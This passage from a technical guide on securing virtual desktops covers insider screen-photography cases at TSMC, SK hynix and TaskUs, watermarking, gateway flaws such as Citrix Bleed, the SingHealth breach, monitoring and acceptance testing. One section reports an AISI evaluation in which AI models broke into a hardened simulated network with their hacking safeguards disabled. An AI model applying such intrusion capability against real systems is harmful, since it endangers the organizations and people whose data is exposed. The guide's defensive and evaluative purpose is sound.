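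Another engineer, who had no permission to use the database, borrowed the logins of unsuspecting colleagues between May 2024 and June 2025. He photographed confidential data and sent it to Chen. The court sentenced him to six years. Two of the colleagues who had opened files were sentenced to three years and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended 10-month sentence for destroying evidence, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

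The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary 150 million New Taiwan dollars, or about $4.8 million. Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft*, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that this was the first ruling since Taiwan revised its security law in 2022 to protect core technologies. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company was involved as an organization. On July 30, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected appeals from Chen and the engineer who had borrowed logins, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

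TSMC reportedly noticed a pattern in employees' logins. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Data Leak Exposes Fragile Triangle* (2025), citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, describes employees who repeatedly opened 2-nanometer data in logins that each lasted exactly three minutes. TSMC then investigated and found that they were connecting from home and photographing the screen. This account dates from the first days of the case, and neither Chan nor Jiji Press repeats it in reporting the verdict. But it is plausible because someone who only wants pictures has no reason to stay logged in.

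The reports describe remote access from company laptops but don't specify whether TSMC streamed the screen or sent the files to them. A phone camera would have captured the screen equally well in either case.

### SK hynix: an iPad in a home office

Courts found Kim, a former employee of SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary, guilty of leaking trade secrets about image sensors. He had printed or photographed the material in 2022 after HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, offered him a job, and he used some of it in his résumé. The employee who printed about 4,000 pages was someone else.

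Kim was sentenced to 18 months at his first trial. In August 2026, Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* reported that the Seoul High Court had upheld the sentence. The judges took into account that Kim had admitted guilt and that investigators had recovered much of the material.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Ex-SK Hynix Employee Took 77 Photos of HBM Technology on iPad*, the indictment also says that in May 2022 Kim took his company laptop to his home office, opened a presentation in an internal document system and photographed it 77 times with an iPad. The presentation covered hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips. The court acquitted Kim on the hybrid bonding charge because the technology didn't fully meet the official definition of "advanced technology", so the acquittal doesn't contradict the claim that he took the photographs.

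An internal audit caught him. The published accounts don't explain what the auditors noticed or whether the document system used a virtual desktop.

### TaskUs: photographs for sale

The TaskUs case rests mostly on allegations. TaskUs is an outsourcing company whose staff in Indore, India, handled customer support for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In September 2025, lawyers for Coinbase customers filed an amended complaint against TaskUs in a US court. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), the complaint alleges that one employee began stealing customer data in September 2024 and sometimes photographed as many as 200 accounts a day. She and others allegedly received $200 a picture from criminals, who used the data to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency.

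Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* attributes some of these claims to prosecutors, but they come from a civil lawsuit. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit", but accepts that two employees stole customer data. It says it dismissed them and told Coinbase immediately. The complaint alleges a much wider conspiracy that included team leaders. TaskUs had asked the court to dismiss the case by the time Weiss wrote.

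Coinbase confirmed the theft to regulators, saying it affected more than 69,000 customers, and expects costs of up to $400 million. Neither account of the complaint covers how TaskUs first noticed the theft or whether the support staff worked on virtual desktops.

### Reading the photograph counts

Reports of these cases give very different numbers, largely because they count different things.

| Case | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
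|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | More than 700 | Photographs by a former engineer named Chen | An early report that TechNode relayed |
| TSMC | More than 10 | Documents obtained with the help of three colleagues | Kuai Keji's report on the final ruling |
| SK hynix | More than 11,000 | Images of company data | Investigators |
| SK hynix | 77 | Photographs of one presentation | The indictment |
| TaskUs | Up to 200 a day | One employee's photographs on her busiest days | The complaint |
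| TaskUs | More than 10,000 | Customers whose data was on her phone | The complaint |

The two TSMC figures are consistent, since 14 documents of 50 pages each would take 700 photographs. The number of documents better indicates what TSMC lost, although it leaves out whatever the engineer with the borrowed logins collected.

The 77 photographs in the SK hynix case are presumably a small part of the 11,000 images that investigators reported, according to Tsai and Chen's *Ex-SK Hynix employee charged in South Korea for leaking chip tech*. The report of the appeal doesn't mention the larger figure.

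The TaskUs peak of 200 photographs a day shouldn't be multiplied by the length of the scheme to estimate the total. At that rate, one employee would have reached 10,000 customers in only 50 working days and earned $40,000 a day. Weiss reports the price as $200 a picture and Infosecurity Magazine as $200 a record, which are the same if each photograph showed one customer.

### Turning photographs into searchable text

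Text-recognition software has made a folder of 11,000 photographs easier to exploit because it does most of the reading that a person once had to do. It finds the edges of the screen in each photograph, straightens the picture, locates the lines of text and converts them into characters. Many phones can do this without extra software. A thief can then search the text for a project name or sort customer records into a spreadsheet.

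The insider who photographs 200 full screens a day collects 800,000 characters, which would take about 67 hours to retype at 200 characters a minute. A program that needs five seconds per picture would finish in 17 minutes. If all 11,000 images in the SK hynix case had held a full screen of text, one person would have needed nearly two working years to retype them, and the software about 15 hours.

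Text-recognition errors matter more for some data than for others. If the software misreads one character in 100, a 4,000-character screen of a memo will contain about 40 mistakes but still be easy to understand. A 64-character encryption key would come out correct only about half the time, but a thief can photograph it several times and compare the results, so the errors offer little protection.

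A thief therefore no longer has to choose what to photograph. She can page quickly through everything she is allowed to open and look for the valuable parts later. But rapid paging is unusual, and the session host can record it.

### Phone bans and supervised rooms

A phone ban works only where the company can enforce it. In the TSMC and SK hynix cases, people reportedly took photographs at home or in restaurants, where a locker at the office entrance would have made no difference. If staff can open the same files at home, an office ban mostly moves the photography there. The company also has to restrict the most sensitive sessions to the protected room.

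Lockers work well against habit and temptation, but less well against someone who hands over an old phone and keeps another in her pocket. Searches or metal detectors can find a second phone, but most offices would consider them excessive. The rule also has to cover tablets, smart glasses and any other device with a camera, since Kim allegedly used an iPad.

A phone ban can fail if staff need their phones for practical reasons. Staff who approve logins on their phones need another method, such as a hardware token. Parents need a number that a school can call. A person with diabetes may rely on a phone to read a glucose sensor. If the company hasn't planned for these needs, managers will grant exceptions informally and soon stop enforcing the ban.

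Supervision makes a hidden phone riskier to use, because photographing a screen takes a visible movement. One supervisor might watch ten desks if they all face the same way. But the TaskUs complaint alleges that team leaders and operations managers took part in the theft, and if so, supervision by the team's own managers would have achieved little. The supervisor should therefore report to a different part of the company. Investigators could also review footage from a camera behind the desks, but a recording sharp enough to show what is on the screens would be another copy of the data.

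The Turing Institute's Tier 3 rule requires a space where outsiders can't see the screen, but this doesn't stop the researcher from photographing the data.

### Webcam monitoring at home

Some companies want similar supervision for people working at home. Software on the laptop checks the webcam feed for a phone, a second person or an empty chair, and blanks the session or alerts a supervisor if it detects one.

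The webcam faces the user, so it can capture a phone raised in front of her face. It may miss one on a stand beside the screen, or one that a companion holds just outside the frame. The software also runs on the endpoint, where malware or a skilled user may be able to feed it false video. The software is more dependable on a managed laptop than on a personal one.

A phone-detection program that checks one frame a second examines 28,800 frames in an eight-hour day. If it mistakes a wallet or a calculator for a phone once in 10,000 frames, each worker triggers about three false alarms a day, which would be more than 500 a day across the robot company's 180 virtual desktop users. Requiring the phone to stay in view for three seconds before the alarm sounds would remove many of these errors, but a worker can take a photograph in about one second.

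The privacy objection is serious. A camera in a home can record children, visitors, religious objects or signs of illness, and some people have only a bedroom to work in. Being watched constantly is also unpleasant for the great majority who would never steal anything.

An employer can reply that the alternative is commuting to a supervised room, and that a camera lets some people work at home who otherwise couldn't. The software can analyze the camera's images on the laptop itself, save nothing unless it detects a phone, and run only while a sensitive session is open. The employer can also point out that it has promised its customers to protect their data.

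That reply is persuasive only if staff can choose the office without a penalty and the company actually discards the video. Even then, it doesn't answer the technical objection. A determined thief can avoid the camera by moving her phone to one side, so the camera mostly intrudes on people who weren't going to steal. Few sessions justify this much monitoring, and most companies would do better to have staff do those in the office.

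Privacy filters are thin films that darken the screen for anyone viewing it from the side, which helps on a train or in an open office. They do not stop the user from photographing the screen from where she sits. They would not have helped TSMC either, because the person at the keyboard was cooperating with the photographer.

### Visible marks

A watermark on the screen can show whose session a photograph came from, although it doesn't prevent the photograph. Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* describes QR codes that appear across the remote desktop. Each code contains a connection or device ID that an administrator can look up. Once watermarking is on, clients that don't support it can't connect.

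As with names on printed pages, the codes may be more useful as a warning than for tracing leaks. But they make the screen more tiring to read, so it makes sense to reserve them for sensitive desktops.

Marks have to be hard to remove. Kim reportedly cropped or edited out SK hynix's logos and confidentiality labels before photographing the documents. He could remove them because they were part of the documents. The session adds a watermark on top of whatever the user opens, so she can't edit it out before taking the picture. She can still crop the photograph afterwards, so codes should repeat across the screen rather than appear in one corner.

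The TSMC case shows two ways tracing could go wrong. A code that identified the connection would have led investigators to the innocent colleagues whose logins the engineer had borrowed. A code that identified the device might have led to him, but only if he used his own work laptop. The company should be able to look up both the connection and the device, and should treat a match as a reason to investigate, since it doesn't prove who held the camera.

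The other risk is that a company deletes its connection records before it needs them. Chen began photographing TSMC's files in August 2023, and the case became public two years later. A company that deletes these records after 90 days could have read the code but not found out whose it was.

### Hidden marks

Hidden marks carry the same information in changes too faint for people to notice. The software might slightly lighten some areas of the background and darken others, in a pattern that encodes a session number in binary. To read the number from a photograph, the company corrects for the camera angle and compares the brightness of the areas.

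Photographing a screen damages such a mark in several ways. The screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera sensor's grid and produces wavy bands. Phones sharpen and compress their pictures, and messaging apps compress them again. Documents are especially difficult to mark because faint changes are easier to see on a plain white page than in a busy photograph, so the mark has to be weaker.

Repetition makes a mark more robust. Suppose that a session number has 32 bits and that photographing the screen flips each copy of a bit 20 percent of the time. If the screen carries nine copies of every bit and the decoder takes a majority vote, it gets about 98 percent of the bits right. Identifying the session requires all 32 bits to be right, which happens only about 53 percent of the time. With 25 copies of each bit, the chance of identifying the session rises to about 99 percent. A close-up that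 shows just over a third of the screen would capture only nine of the 25 copies, which would lower the chance to 53 percent again.

Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a product that recovers 98 percent of bits may fail to identify nearly half the photographs unless it has good error correction. A buyer reading a published test or a vendor's brochure should therefore ask what share of photographs the product traced to the right session, and how often it identified the wrong one.

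The company should then test the mark on its own monitors. It could have ten people photograph ordinary documents with their phones, straight on and at an angle, and send half the pictures through a messaging app. If the decoder fails on most of the pictures sent through the app, the mark is unlikely to help with a real leak.

A thief can defeat both visible and hidden watermarks by using text recognition on a photograph and passing on only the text. The criminals who allegedly bought photographs from TaskUs staff needed names and account details, and the customers they called never saw the photographs. In that case, watermarks would have been useful mainly for linking images on a seized phone to particular sessions.

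A watermark made by varying a document's wording survives text recognition. If a document has ten places where either of two phrases would do, the company can produce 1,024 versions and give each reader a different one. Somebody has to write the alternatives and check that none changes the meaning, so this suits a bid or a strategy paper better than source code. Two readers who compare their copies will also spot the differences.

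### Choosing controls for the robot company

The robot company should turn on capture blocking for all 180 virtual desktops, because it costs little and hinders malicious callers who rely on screen sharing. The milder option is a sensible start for the designers, who often present drawings from inside the session. Developers of the control software could have the stricter one.

Controls on phone cameras should be more selective, because a few files may contain the method that gives the robots their advantage. If eight developers need those files, the company could put their desks in a room with phone lockers outside, allow the files to open only there, and issue hardware tokens for login. Repeating QR codes on those eight virtual desktops would further deter photography without annoying the other 172 users.

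An organization shouldn't put webcams in anyone's home. The money would be better spent on detecting unusual access, which is reportedly how TSMC caught its engineers. If a developer opens 40 unfamiliar files in a series of three-minute logins, the server has a record of it no matter how she copies the screen.

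## Securing and monitoring the servers behind the session

Virtual desktops move data off many laptops and put it behind a few gateways, brokers, hypervisors and administrator accounts, so a break-in there can expose everyone's work at once.

If the robot company's 180 virtual desktop users instead kept their files on their own laptops, and each laptop had a 2 percent chance of a break-in every year, the company would lose an average of 3.6 people's files a year. If it moved all the files to a central system with the same 2 percent risk, the average loss would be the same, but the company would have a 1-in-50 chance each year of losing everyone's files at once.

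On these assumptions, centralizing lowers the average loss only if the central system is harder to break into than one laptop. It should be, because a few specialists can guard a dozen servers more closely than 180 laptops. But a company that could survive losing a few people's files each year might not survive losing everyone's files at once.

### What an attacker gains from each component

| Component | What an attacker who controls it gains |
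|---|---|
| Gateway | A foothold in the company's network, and often the tokens that keep users logged in |
| Web front end | Passwords as staff type them, and a way to send staff to a fake desktop |
| Broker | A way into desktops that belong to other people, and a list of who is working |
| Session host | The screen, keystrokes and files of everyone using it, which may be dozens of people on a multi-session host |
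| Hypervisor | The memory and disks of every virtual desktop on that server, without logging in to any of them |
| Golden image | A way to plant a program in every desktop built from it |
| File server | The files themselves, at network speed |
| Administrator account | Anything the account can change, such as redirection settings, user permissions and logs |

Someone who controls the file server could copy a terabyte over a 10 Gbit/s internal link in about 13 minutes, but would still have to get it out of the company's network. The hypervisor is nearly as valuable to an attacker, and security software inside a virtual desktop is unlikely to notice someone copying the desktop's memory through the hypervisor.

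A company that uses Azure Virtual Desktop doesn't have to patch the gateway and broker, which Microsoft runs, but it can't inspect them either.

### Citrix Bleed: entering a session without logging in

When a user logs in through a gateway, the gateway issues a session token so that she doesn't have to log in again with every click. Anyone else who presents that token can enter her session.

In 2023 attackers exploited Citrix Bleed, a flaw that leaked these tokens from NetScaler Gateway (the current name for Citrix Gateway) and the related NetScaler ADC, which distributes traffic among servers. That November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) issued a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies about attacks that used the flaw, carried out by affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group.

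According to the advisory, the attacker sent the gateway a web request with a specially crafted "Host" header, the line that normally names the website a user wants. The gateway replied with part of its memory, which could include a valid token. With the token, the attacker could open a session without a username, password or multifactor prompt. CISA warned that attackers could then collect more credentials, move to other systems and take data. Checking the user's device at login wouldn't stop this, because the attacker doesn't go through the login.

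Attackers were using the CitrixBleed flaw by August 2023, and Citrix published its advisory on October 10. The security company Tenable explains in *CVE-2023-4966 (CitrixBleed)* that stolen tokens could still work after the update, so organizations had to install the fix and also end the sessions those tokens belonged to.

In 2025, Help Net Security's *Critical Citrix NetScaler bug fixed, upgrade ASAP! (CVE-2025-5777)* reported a similar flaw that could leak tokens from a gateway's memory. Citrix urged customers to update and end active sessions, although there was no sign of attacks at the time. According to the security vendor Penligent, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on July 10 and set a deadline of the next day to fix it. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-5777*, includes an instruction to stop using the product if no mitigation is available.

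### More gateway attacks in 2026

Attackers exploited several more NetScaler flaws in 2026. In March they began using one that again let them read the appliance's memory, according to TechRadar's *Critical Citrix NetScaler flaw gets official patch warning from CISA*. SecurityWeek reported that they started exploiting another within 24 hours of its disclosure.

The official description of a flaw can understate the danger. Citrix fixed CVE-2026-8452 on June 30 and described its effects as unpredictable behavior and denial of service, according to Help Net Security's *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)*. An administrator might reasonably have delayed fixing a flaw that seemed only to cause crashes. Researchers published working attack code on August 14, and attackers were soon installing web shells, hidden pages that let them run commands on the gateway.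 Arghire's *Citrix Patches 10 Critical NetScaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in November Citrix fixed ten critical flaws that it described in much the same way.

Even prompt patching has limits. Jones reported in *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (2026) that suspected state-linked attackers caused widespread disruption across Europe and North America in late September. In *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification* (2026), Jones warned customers to check for a break-in before patching, because the upgrade might not fully clean an infected system. Within days, attackers were using another flaw against fully patched gateways, according to Kovacs's *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* (2026).

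Despite this record, rival gateways aren't necessarily safer, because attackers and researchers look hardest at popular products. Any company that relies on a gateway should plan for days when it is unsafe and no fix exists.

### SingHealth: from Citrix servers to a patient database

In 2018 attackers used Citrix servers to reach the patient database of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public healthcare institutions. Lim (2019) reports in *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated* that they copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients and the outpatient medicine records of 160,000. They also repeatedly targeted the prime minister's records, according to the minister's statement to parliament, *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (MDDI, 2019).

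A committee led by a retired judge investigated the attack on SingHealth and published its report in January 2019. The attackers had entered the network in August 2017, probably through phishing, according to SecurityBrief Asia's account of the report. Two months earlier, SingHealth had moved the database from Singapore General Hospital to a private cloud. Techgoondu (2018) reported from the hearings that the hospital's Citrix servers still had an open network connection to the database, and that one administrator account had the password "P@ssw0rd".

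TechTarget reported that staff had kept the connection for administrative tools and custom applications, but that the committee found it unnecessary. The patient records were not stored on the Citrix servers, but the attackers could use those servers to reach the database.

The theft lasted from June 27 to July 4. While the attack was happening, some administrators noticed unauthorized logins to the Citrix servers, unfamiliar software and suspicious database queries. According to inquiry findings reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2019), the committee commended their vigilance but found that staff lacked the awareness, training and resources to understand the signs and respond effectively.

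The committee made 16 recommendations, seven of them priorities, according to OpenGov Asia. Singapore's Ministry of Health (2019) told healthcare providers that the recommendations ranged from essential cyber hygiene to more advanced measures. The priorities included tighter control and closer monitoring of administrator accounts, and better incident response.

### How cheaply AI can attack a hardened network

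The SingHealth attackers spent about ten months inside the network before the main theft, but AI can now find a way through some hardened networks in less than a day.

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

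*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which the models started with network access but no login for the company's Windows domains. They had to obtain the administrator's password hash for the domain that held the research. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that can itself help an attacker log in. The defenses included automated protection on each computer and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

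Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, and the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching, and a router error let the models reach protected internal services sooner than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud sign-in service.

The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, and expected freely available models to have similar abilities during 2027.

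A VDI system often depends on the same kind of Windows domains and administrator accounts as those in Zero Energy. Although Zero Energy didn't test virtual desktops specifically, its result is a good reason to patch faster and to have someone monitoring at night.

### Responding to a gateway flaw

KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. For a gateway flaw that attackers may already be using, a sensible order is:

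1. Disconnect the gateway from the internet if no fix is available.
2. Save its logs and a copy of its memory and disk, then look for signs of a break-in.
3. Update every gateway in the group, or rebuild any that an attacker may have entered.
4. End every session, including those that users have left disconnected.
5. Replace the passwords, keys and certificates stored on the gateway.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the company ends sessions while one gateway is still vulnerable, an attacker can steal the new tokens as people log back in. Penligent gives the same order for the 2025 flaw.

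Disconnecting the gateway cuts off everyone who works from home. The robot company should therefore give its office a separate internal route to the virtual desktops, so that people can work from there instead. It should also choose in advance who may order the disconnection, because that person may have to decide at midnight with little evidence.

### Limiting how far an attacker can get

The robot company's administrators already have dedicated workstations, and the hypervisor's management page should accept connections only from these. The hypervisor's accounts should be separate from the company's main user directory, or an attacker who takes over the directory will get the hypervisor too. Administrators also need separate accounts for separate jobs, so that someone who steals the account for resetting passwords can't use it to copy a virtual desktop's disk.

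Two people should approve any change to the golden image or the redirection settings, so that an attacker with one stolen account can't plant a program in 180 desktops or turn drive redirection back on.

Virtual desktops rarely need to contact each other, so firewall rules should block that traffic and let each session host reach only the services its users need. Each permitted connection should have a named owner and a review date, a practice that might have exposed the leftover link at SingHealth. A network firewall can't separate users who share a session host's operating system, so the eight developers with the most sensitive files should have single-session hosts.

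Rebuilding desktops from a clean image removes programs that an attacker has left on them. Nonpersistent desktops are rebuilt at every logout. The robot company could rebuild its developers' persistent desktops once a month, if their code and settings are stored elsewhere. A rebuild doesn't help if the attacker has changed the image, hidden a script in the user's saved settings or stolen her password.

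The gateway, broker, hypervisors and file servers should send their logs immediately to a separate system that VDI administrators can read but not change. Otherwise, an attacker who steals an administrator's account could delete the logs.

### What to monitor

The thresholds below are starting points for the robot company, which should adjust them after a month of normal use.

| Signal | Where to measure it | When to raise an alert | Possible innocent cause |
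|---|---|---|---|
| Data a session host sends outside the company | Firewall | More than 200 MB a day or 2 GB a month for one user | A large approved upload |
| Screen data sent to the endpoint | Gateway, or the session host if traffic can bypass the gateway | Twice the user's normal daily amount, or 12 hours of continuous streaming | A designer rotating 3D models |
| Files opened or database records returned | File server and database | Five times the user's normal daily number | A new project |
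| Login times and lengths | Broker | Work between midnight and 5 a.m., or many very short logins like those TSMC reportedly noticed | A deadline, travel or a bad connection |
| Changes to security settings | Broker and hypervisor | Any change without an approved request | An emergency repair |
| Decoy documents | File server | Anyone opens one | A backup or search program |

Outbound data needs a monthly threshold as well as a daily one. A thief who sends out 199 MB every working day never reaches the daily threshold but takes about 4 GB a month. The monthly threshold would catch the thief after 11 working days.

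Screen traffic is harder to interpret. A session that streams at 5 Mbit/s sends about 18 GB in eight hours and 54 GB in 24, so an attacker who displays files all night should stand out. But malware on the laptop that records what the user opens during the day adds nothing to the traffic from the session host. The session may look completely normal, so the company has to detect the malware on the laptop.

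A search for every file containing the word "controller" may be ordinary work, but a search for "password" across the whole file server is reason to call the user. The system should compare people who do similar jobs, since testers and designers open very different numbers of files. It should also count each person's activity across all sessions, or a thief can stay under the limit by logging out and back in.

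Activity at unusual hours is a weak signal on its own. If each of the 180 users triggers the alert on 1 percent of working days, security staff will get nearly two false alarms a day. If the alert for opening too many files were just as noisy and the two were unrelated, both would go off for the same user on the same day only about once every 56 working days across all users. In practice they would coincide more often, because people with deadlines tend to work late and open more files.

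### Recording sessions

A video of the session can show an investigator what someone did after opening a file, which an access log often can't. But recording all 180 users at 5 Mbit/s would produce about 3.2 TB in an eight-hour day, and nobody would watch most of it. Recording only the eight developers would produce 144 GB in the same period. The company should also record administrators' sessions, because an administrator can do the most damage.

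Session recordings contain any secrets that appeared on the screen, along with any personal messages the user opened. They should be stored on a separate encrypted server, and anyone who wants to view one should have to give a reason and get approval from two people. Staff should know when the company records them and how long it keeps the video.

### Planting decoy documents

A decoy document is a realistic file that nobody needs for work. The robot company could put one called "Arm controller signing keys" beside its real control software and raise an alert whenever someone opens it. The file could contain a fake password that doesn't unlock anything and triggers a second alert if anyone tries it.

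Decoy files are best at catching people who copy files indiscriminately. If one file in 100 is a decoy, a thief who takes 200 at random has about an 87 percent chance of taking at least one. An insider who knows which file she wants will probably avoid them all. Large numbers of decoys also waste honest staff's time, so it is better to start with a few in the most sensitive folders.

Some decoys contact an outside server when someone opens them, but this fails if the thief reads them offline. Logging access at the file server is more reliable. Before relying on the alerts, the company has to exclude the backup, search and antivirus programs that routinely open every file. It should exclude them by account and server, not by program name, because an attacker could give his own program a familiar name to avoid the alert.

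### Acting on an alert

In 2026 CISA's testers got into both a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly detected and blocked the attack, while the government organization failed to act on its alerts, as Starks reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026). SingHealth's staff had also noticed warning signs but did not respond effectively.

The robot company needs someone on duty at all hours who can suspend a user's access without asking a manager. If nobody reads a 7 p.m. alert until 9 a.m., an attacker has 14 hours, nearly the median time GPT-6.2 Astra needed to solve Zero Energy. A company too small for this could pay an outside monitoring service, but that service must also have permission to suspend access.

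The person on duty should cut the session host off from the network and save a copy of its memory and disk before ending the session, because logging the user out of a nonpersistent desktop would delete much of the evidence. The person on duty should also revoke the user's tokens and call the user at a number from the company directory, since someone else may be controlling the session.

### An acceptance test with harmless data

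Before putting real data on the system, the company should test every way data could leave it. The testers need a document with an unusual phrase they can search for later, and a 100 MB file of random data, which compression can't shrink. They should log in with ordinary staff permissions, because an administrator's account may bypass some restrictions.

| Channel | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
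| Clipboard, session to laptop | Copy text, a picture and a file | All three fail |
| Clipboard, laptop to session | Paste text as a designer and as a developer with an exception | Only the developer succeeds |
| Drives and USB | Connect a memory stick and try to save the document to it | The session can't use the stick |
| Printing | Print to a laptop printer, then an office printer | Only the office printer works, and the log names the user |
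| Screen capture | Take a screenshot and share the laptop's screen in a meeting | The session's contents don't appear |
| Phone camera | Photograph a desktop that has QR codes | The photograph works, and an administrator can trace it |
| Web and email | Send the random file to a test account, including one on an approved site | Every attempt fails |
| DNS | Look up a made-up name under a domain the company owns | The domain's outside server receives no request |
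| Transfer point | Submit one export with approval and one without | Only the approved file leaves, and the system keeps a copy |
| Internal network | Connect to another session host and to the hypervisor's management page | Both attempts fail |
| Old session token | Save a test user's token, end the session at the gateway and present the token again | The gateway asks for a new login |
| Logs | Try to delete an entry using a VDI administrator's account | The entry remains |
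| Decoy document | Open one at 2 a.m. | The person on duty responds within the agreed time |

The testers should repeat the endpoint tests on every type of laptop and client app the company allows, and confirm that an unapproved laptop can't connect. Afterwards they should search each laptop's disk for the unusual phrase, in case the client app or editor saved a copy. They should also check that the logs include every blocked attempt they expected to find there.

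The company should delay the launch until it has blocked every forbidden channel that still works. It also needs to fix any permitted channel that fails, because staff will look for another way to do the job. It should repeat the full test after major updates and at least twice a year, and rerun the relevant rows whenever it grants an exception or changes a policy.

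## Measuring what the arrangement costs and saves in work

A virtual desktop can pass every security test and still be so slow or awkward that staff avoid it. Small losses of time also add up. If 500 people each lose six minutes a day, that is about 11,500 hours of work over a 230-day year.

### What staff gain

The main gain over an air gap is that staff keep ordinary email and web access. A designer can look up a part on a supplier's website while her drawing stays on the server. She can also start the drawing in the office and finish it at home in the same session, if the company allows access from both places.

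Staff can also use powerful machines that sit next to the data. Downloading a 100 GB dataset to a laptop over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes more than two hours, while a session host could read it over a 10 Gbit/s internal link in 80 seconds. Long jobs keep running when the user closes her laptop. They also don't compete with her video calls, which slow down builds (the conversion of source code into a working program) on a laptop, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why are Cloud Development Environments Spiking in Popularity, Now?*

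The arrangement also makes it easier for people to join and leave. A new employee needs an approved device and an account, but nobody has to load project files onto the laptop. Slack, the workplace messaging company, set out to give engineers a fresh development environment within a couple of minutes. When a contractor leaves, an employer can disable her account without retrieving files from her laptop.

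These gains vary a lot between jobs. Someone who writes short reports has little use for a 48-core server, and delay may bother her less than it bothers a designer.

### How delay affects pointing

The clearest controlled evidence on delay is more than 30 years old. *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993) tested eight experienced mouse users as they moved a cursor onto targets of different sizes and at different distances. The computer delayed each mouse movement by one of four amounts. Each person did more than 1,000 trials, and the order of the delays varied so that practice wouldn't favor one of them.

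| Delay | Average time to hit the target | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 ms | 0.91 seconds | 3.6% |
| 25 ms | 0.93 seconds | 3.6% |
| 75 ms | 1.06 seconds | 4.9% |
| 225 ms | 1.49 seconds | 11.3% |

People took 16 percent longer at a 75 ms delay than at the shortest delay. At 225 ms, they took 64 percent longer and made about three times as many errors.

Delay did more harm when the target was small or far away. MacKenzie and Ware measured difficulty in bits, using the formula log₂(distance ÷ width + 1). A button 24 pixels wide and 360 pixels away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Their model, which explained 93.5 percent of the variation in average times, predicts the time in milliseconds:

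time = 230 + (169 + delay) × difficulty

Each millisecond of delay therefore adds about 4 ms to the time needed to hit that button, possibly because people make several small corrections as they approach a target and have to wait for the screen after each one. An extra 50 ms of delay would add a fifth of a second to the movement, so someone who made 1,800 such movements a day would lose six minutes.

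That estimate is probably too high for ordinary clicking on a virtual desktop. MacKenzie and Ware delayed the cursor, but many remote desktop clients draw the cursor on the laptop, so it moves immediately and only the response to a click is delayed. The model fits dragging and drawing better, because the user has to watch an object that the server is moving.

### Typing, 3D work and video

Delay should slow a fluent typist less than it slows someone dragging objects, because she doesn't wait to see each letter. At 60 words a minute she types about five letters a second, so a 100 ms delay puts the screen only half a letter behind. But when she deletes a mistake, she may delete too much before the screen catches up, and the delay can annoy her all day even if it hardly changes her speed.

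3D work is more sensitive to delay. In an experiment described in *Effects of variation in system responsiveness on user performance in virtual environments* (2025), people controlled a cursor with a 3D tracker, and delays of even 50 ms harmed their performance. Ware and Balakrishnan, in *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, found that delay in tracking the hand was critical but delay in tracking the head mattered relatively little. When the targets were small, even small delays harmed performance considerably.

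Those participants used special displays and trackers, so the results don't transfer directly to a designer with a mouse. The results still suggest testing tasks in which the designer's hand and the picture have to move together, such as rotating a model or dragging a part into place. Menus may work well even when rotating a large assembly is unbearable.

Video depends more on bandwidth and compression than on latency. A viewer may not notice that a film started 100 ms late, but will notice blurred or missing frames. *Remote access protocols for Desktop-as-a-Service solutions* (Magaña, Sesma and colleagues, 2019) compared five remote desktop protocols by replaying the same recorded sessions of office work, web browsing and video through each one. Web browsing produced heavier bursts of traffic than playing a video on the desktop, because the server had to draw every animation on the page.

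Magaña and colleagues found that Amazon's virtual desktop gave reasonable quality but used a lot of bandwidth, while TeamViewer, a remote support program, used less bandwidth but had poorer picture quality and was less responsive. These results shouldn't decide a purchase today, because the tests used a Windows 7 desktop and Citrix software of the same era. Citrix also ran on a local server with more memory than the others had, and the quality scores came from comparing video recordings at each end, not from a panel of users.

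### Where the delay comes from

Some of the delay is unavoidable because a signal in optical fiber travels only about 200 km per millisecond. If the session host is 5,000 km away, the round trip takes at least 50 ms, however fast the user's broadband is. Magaña and colleagues measured 53 ms between their university in Spain and Amazon's data center in Ireland.

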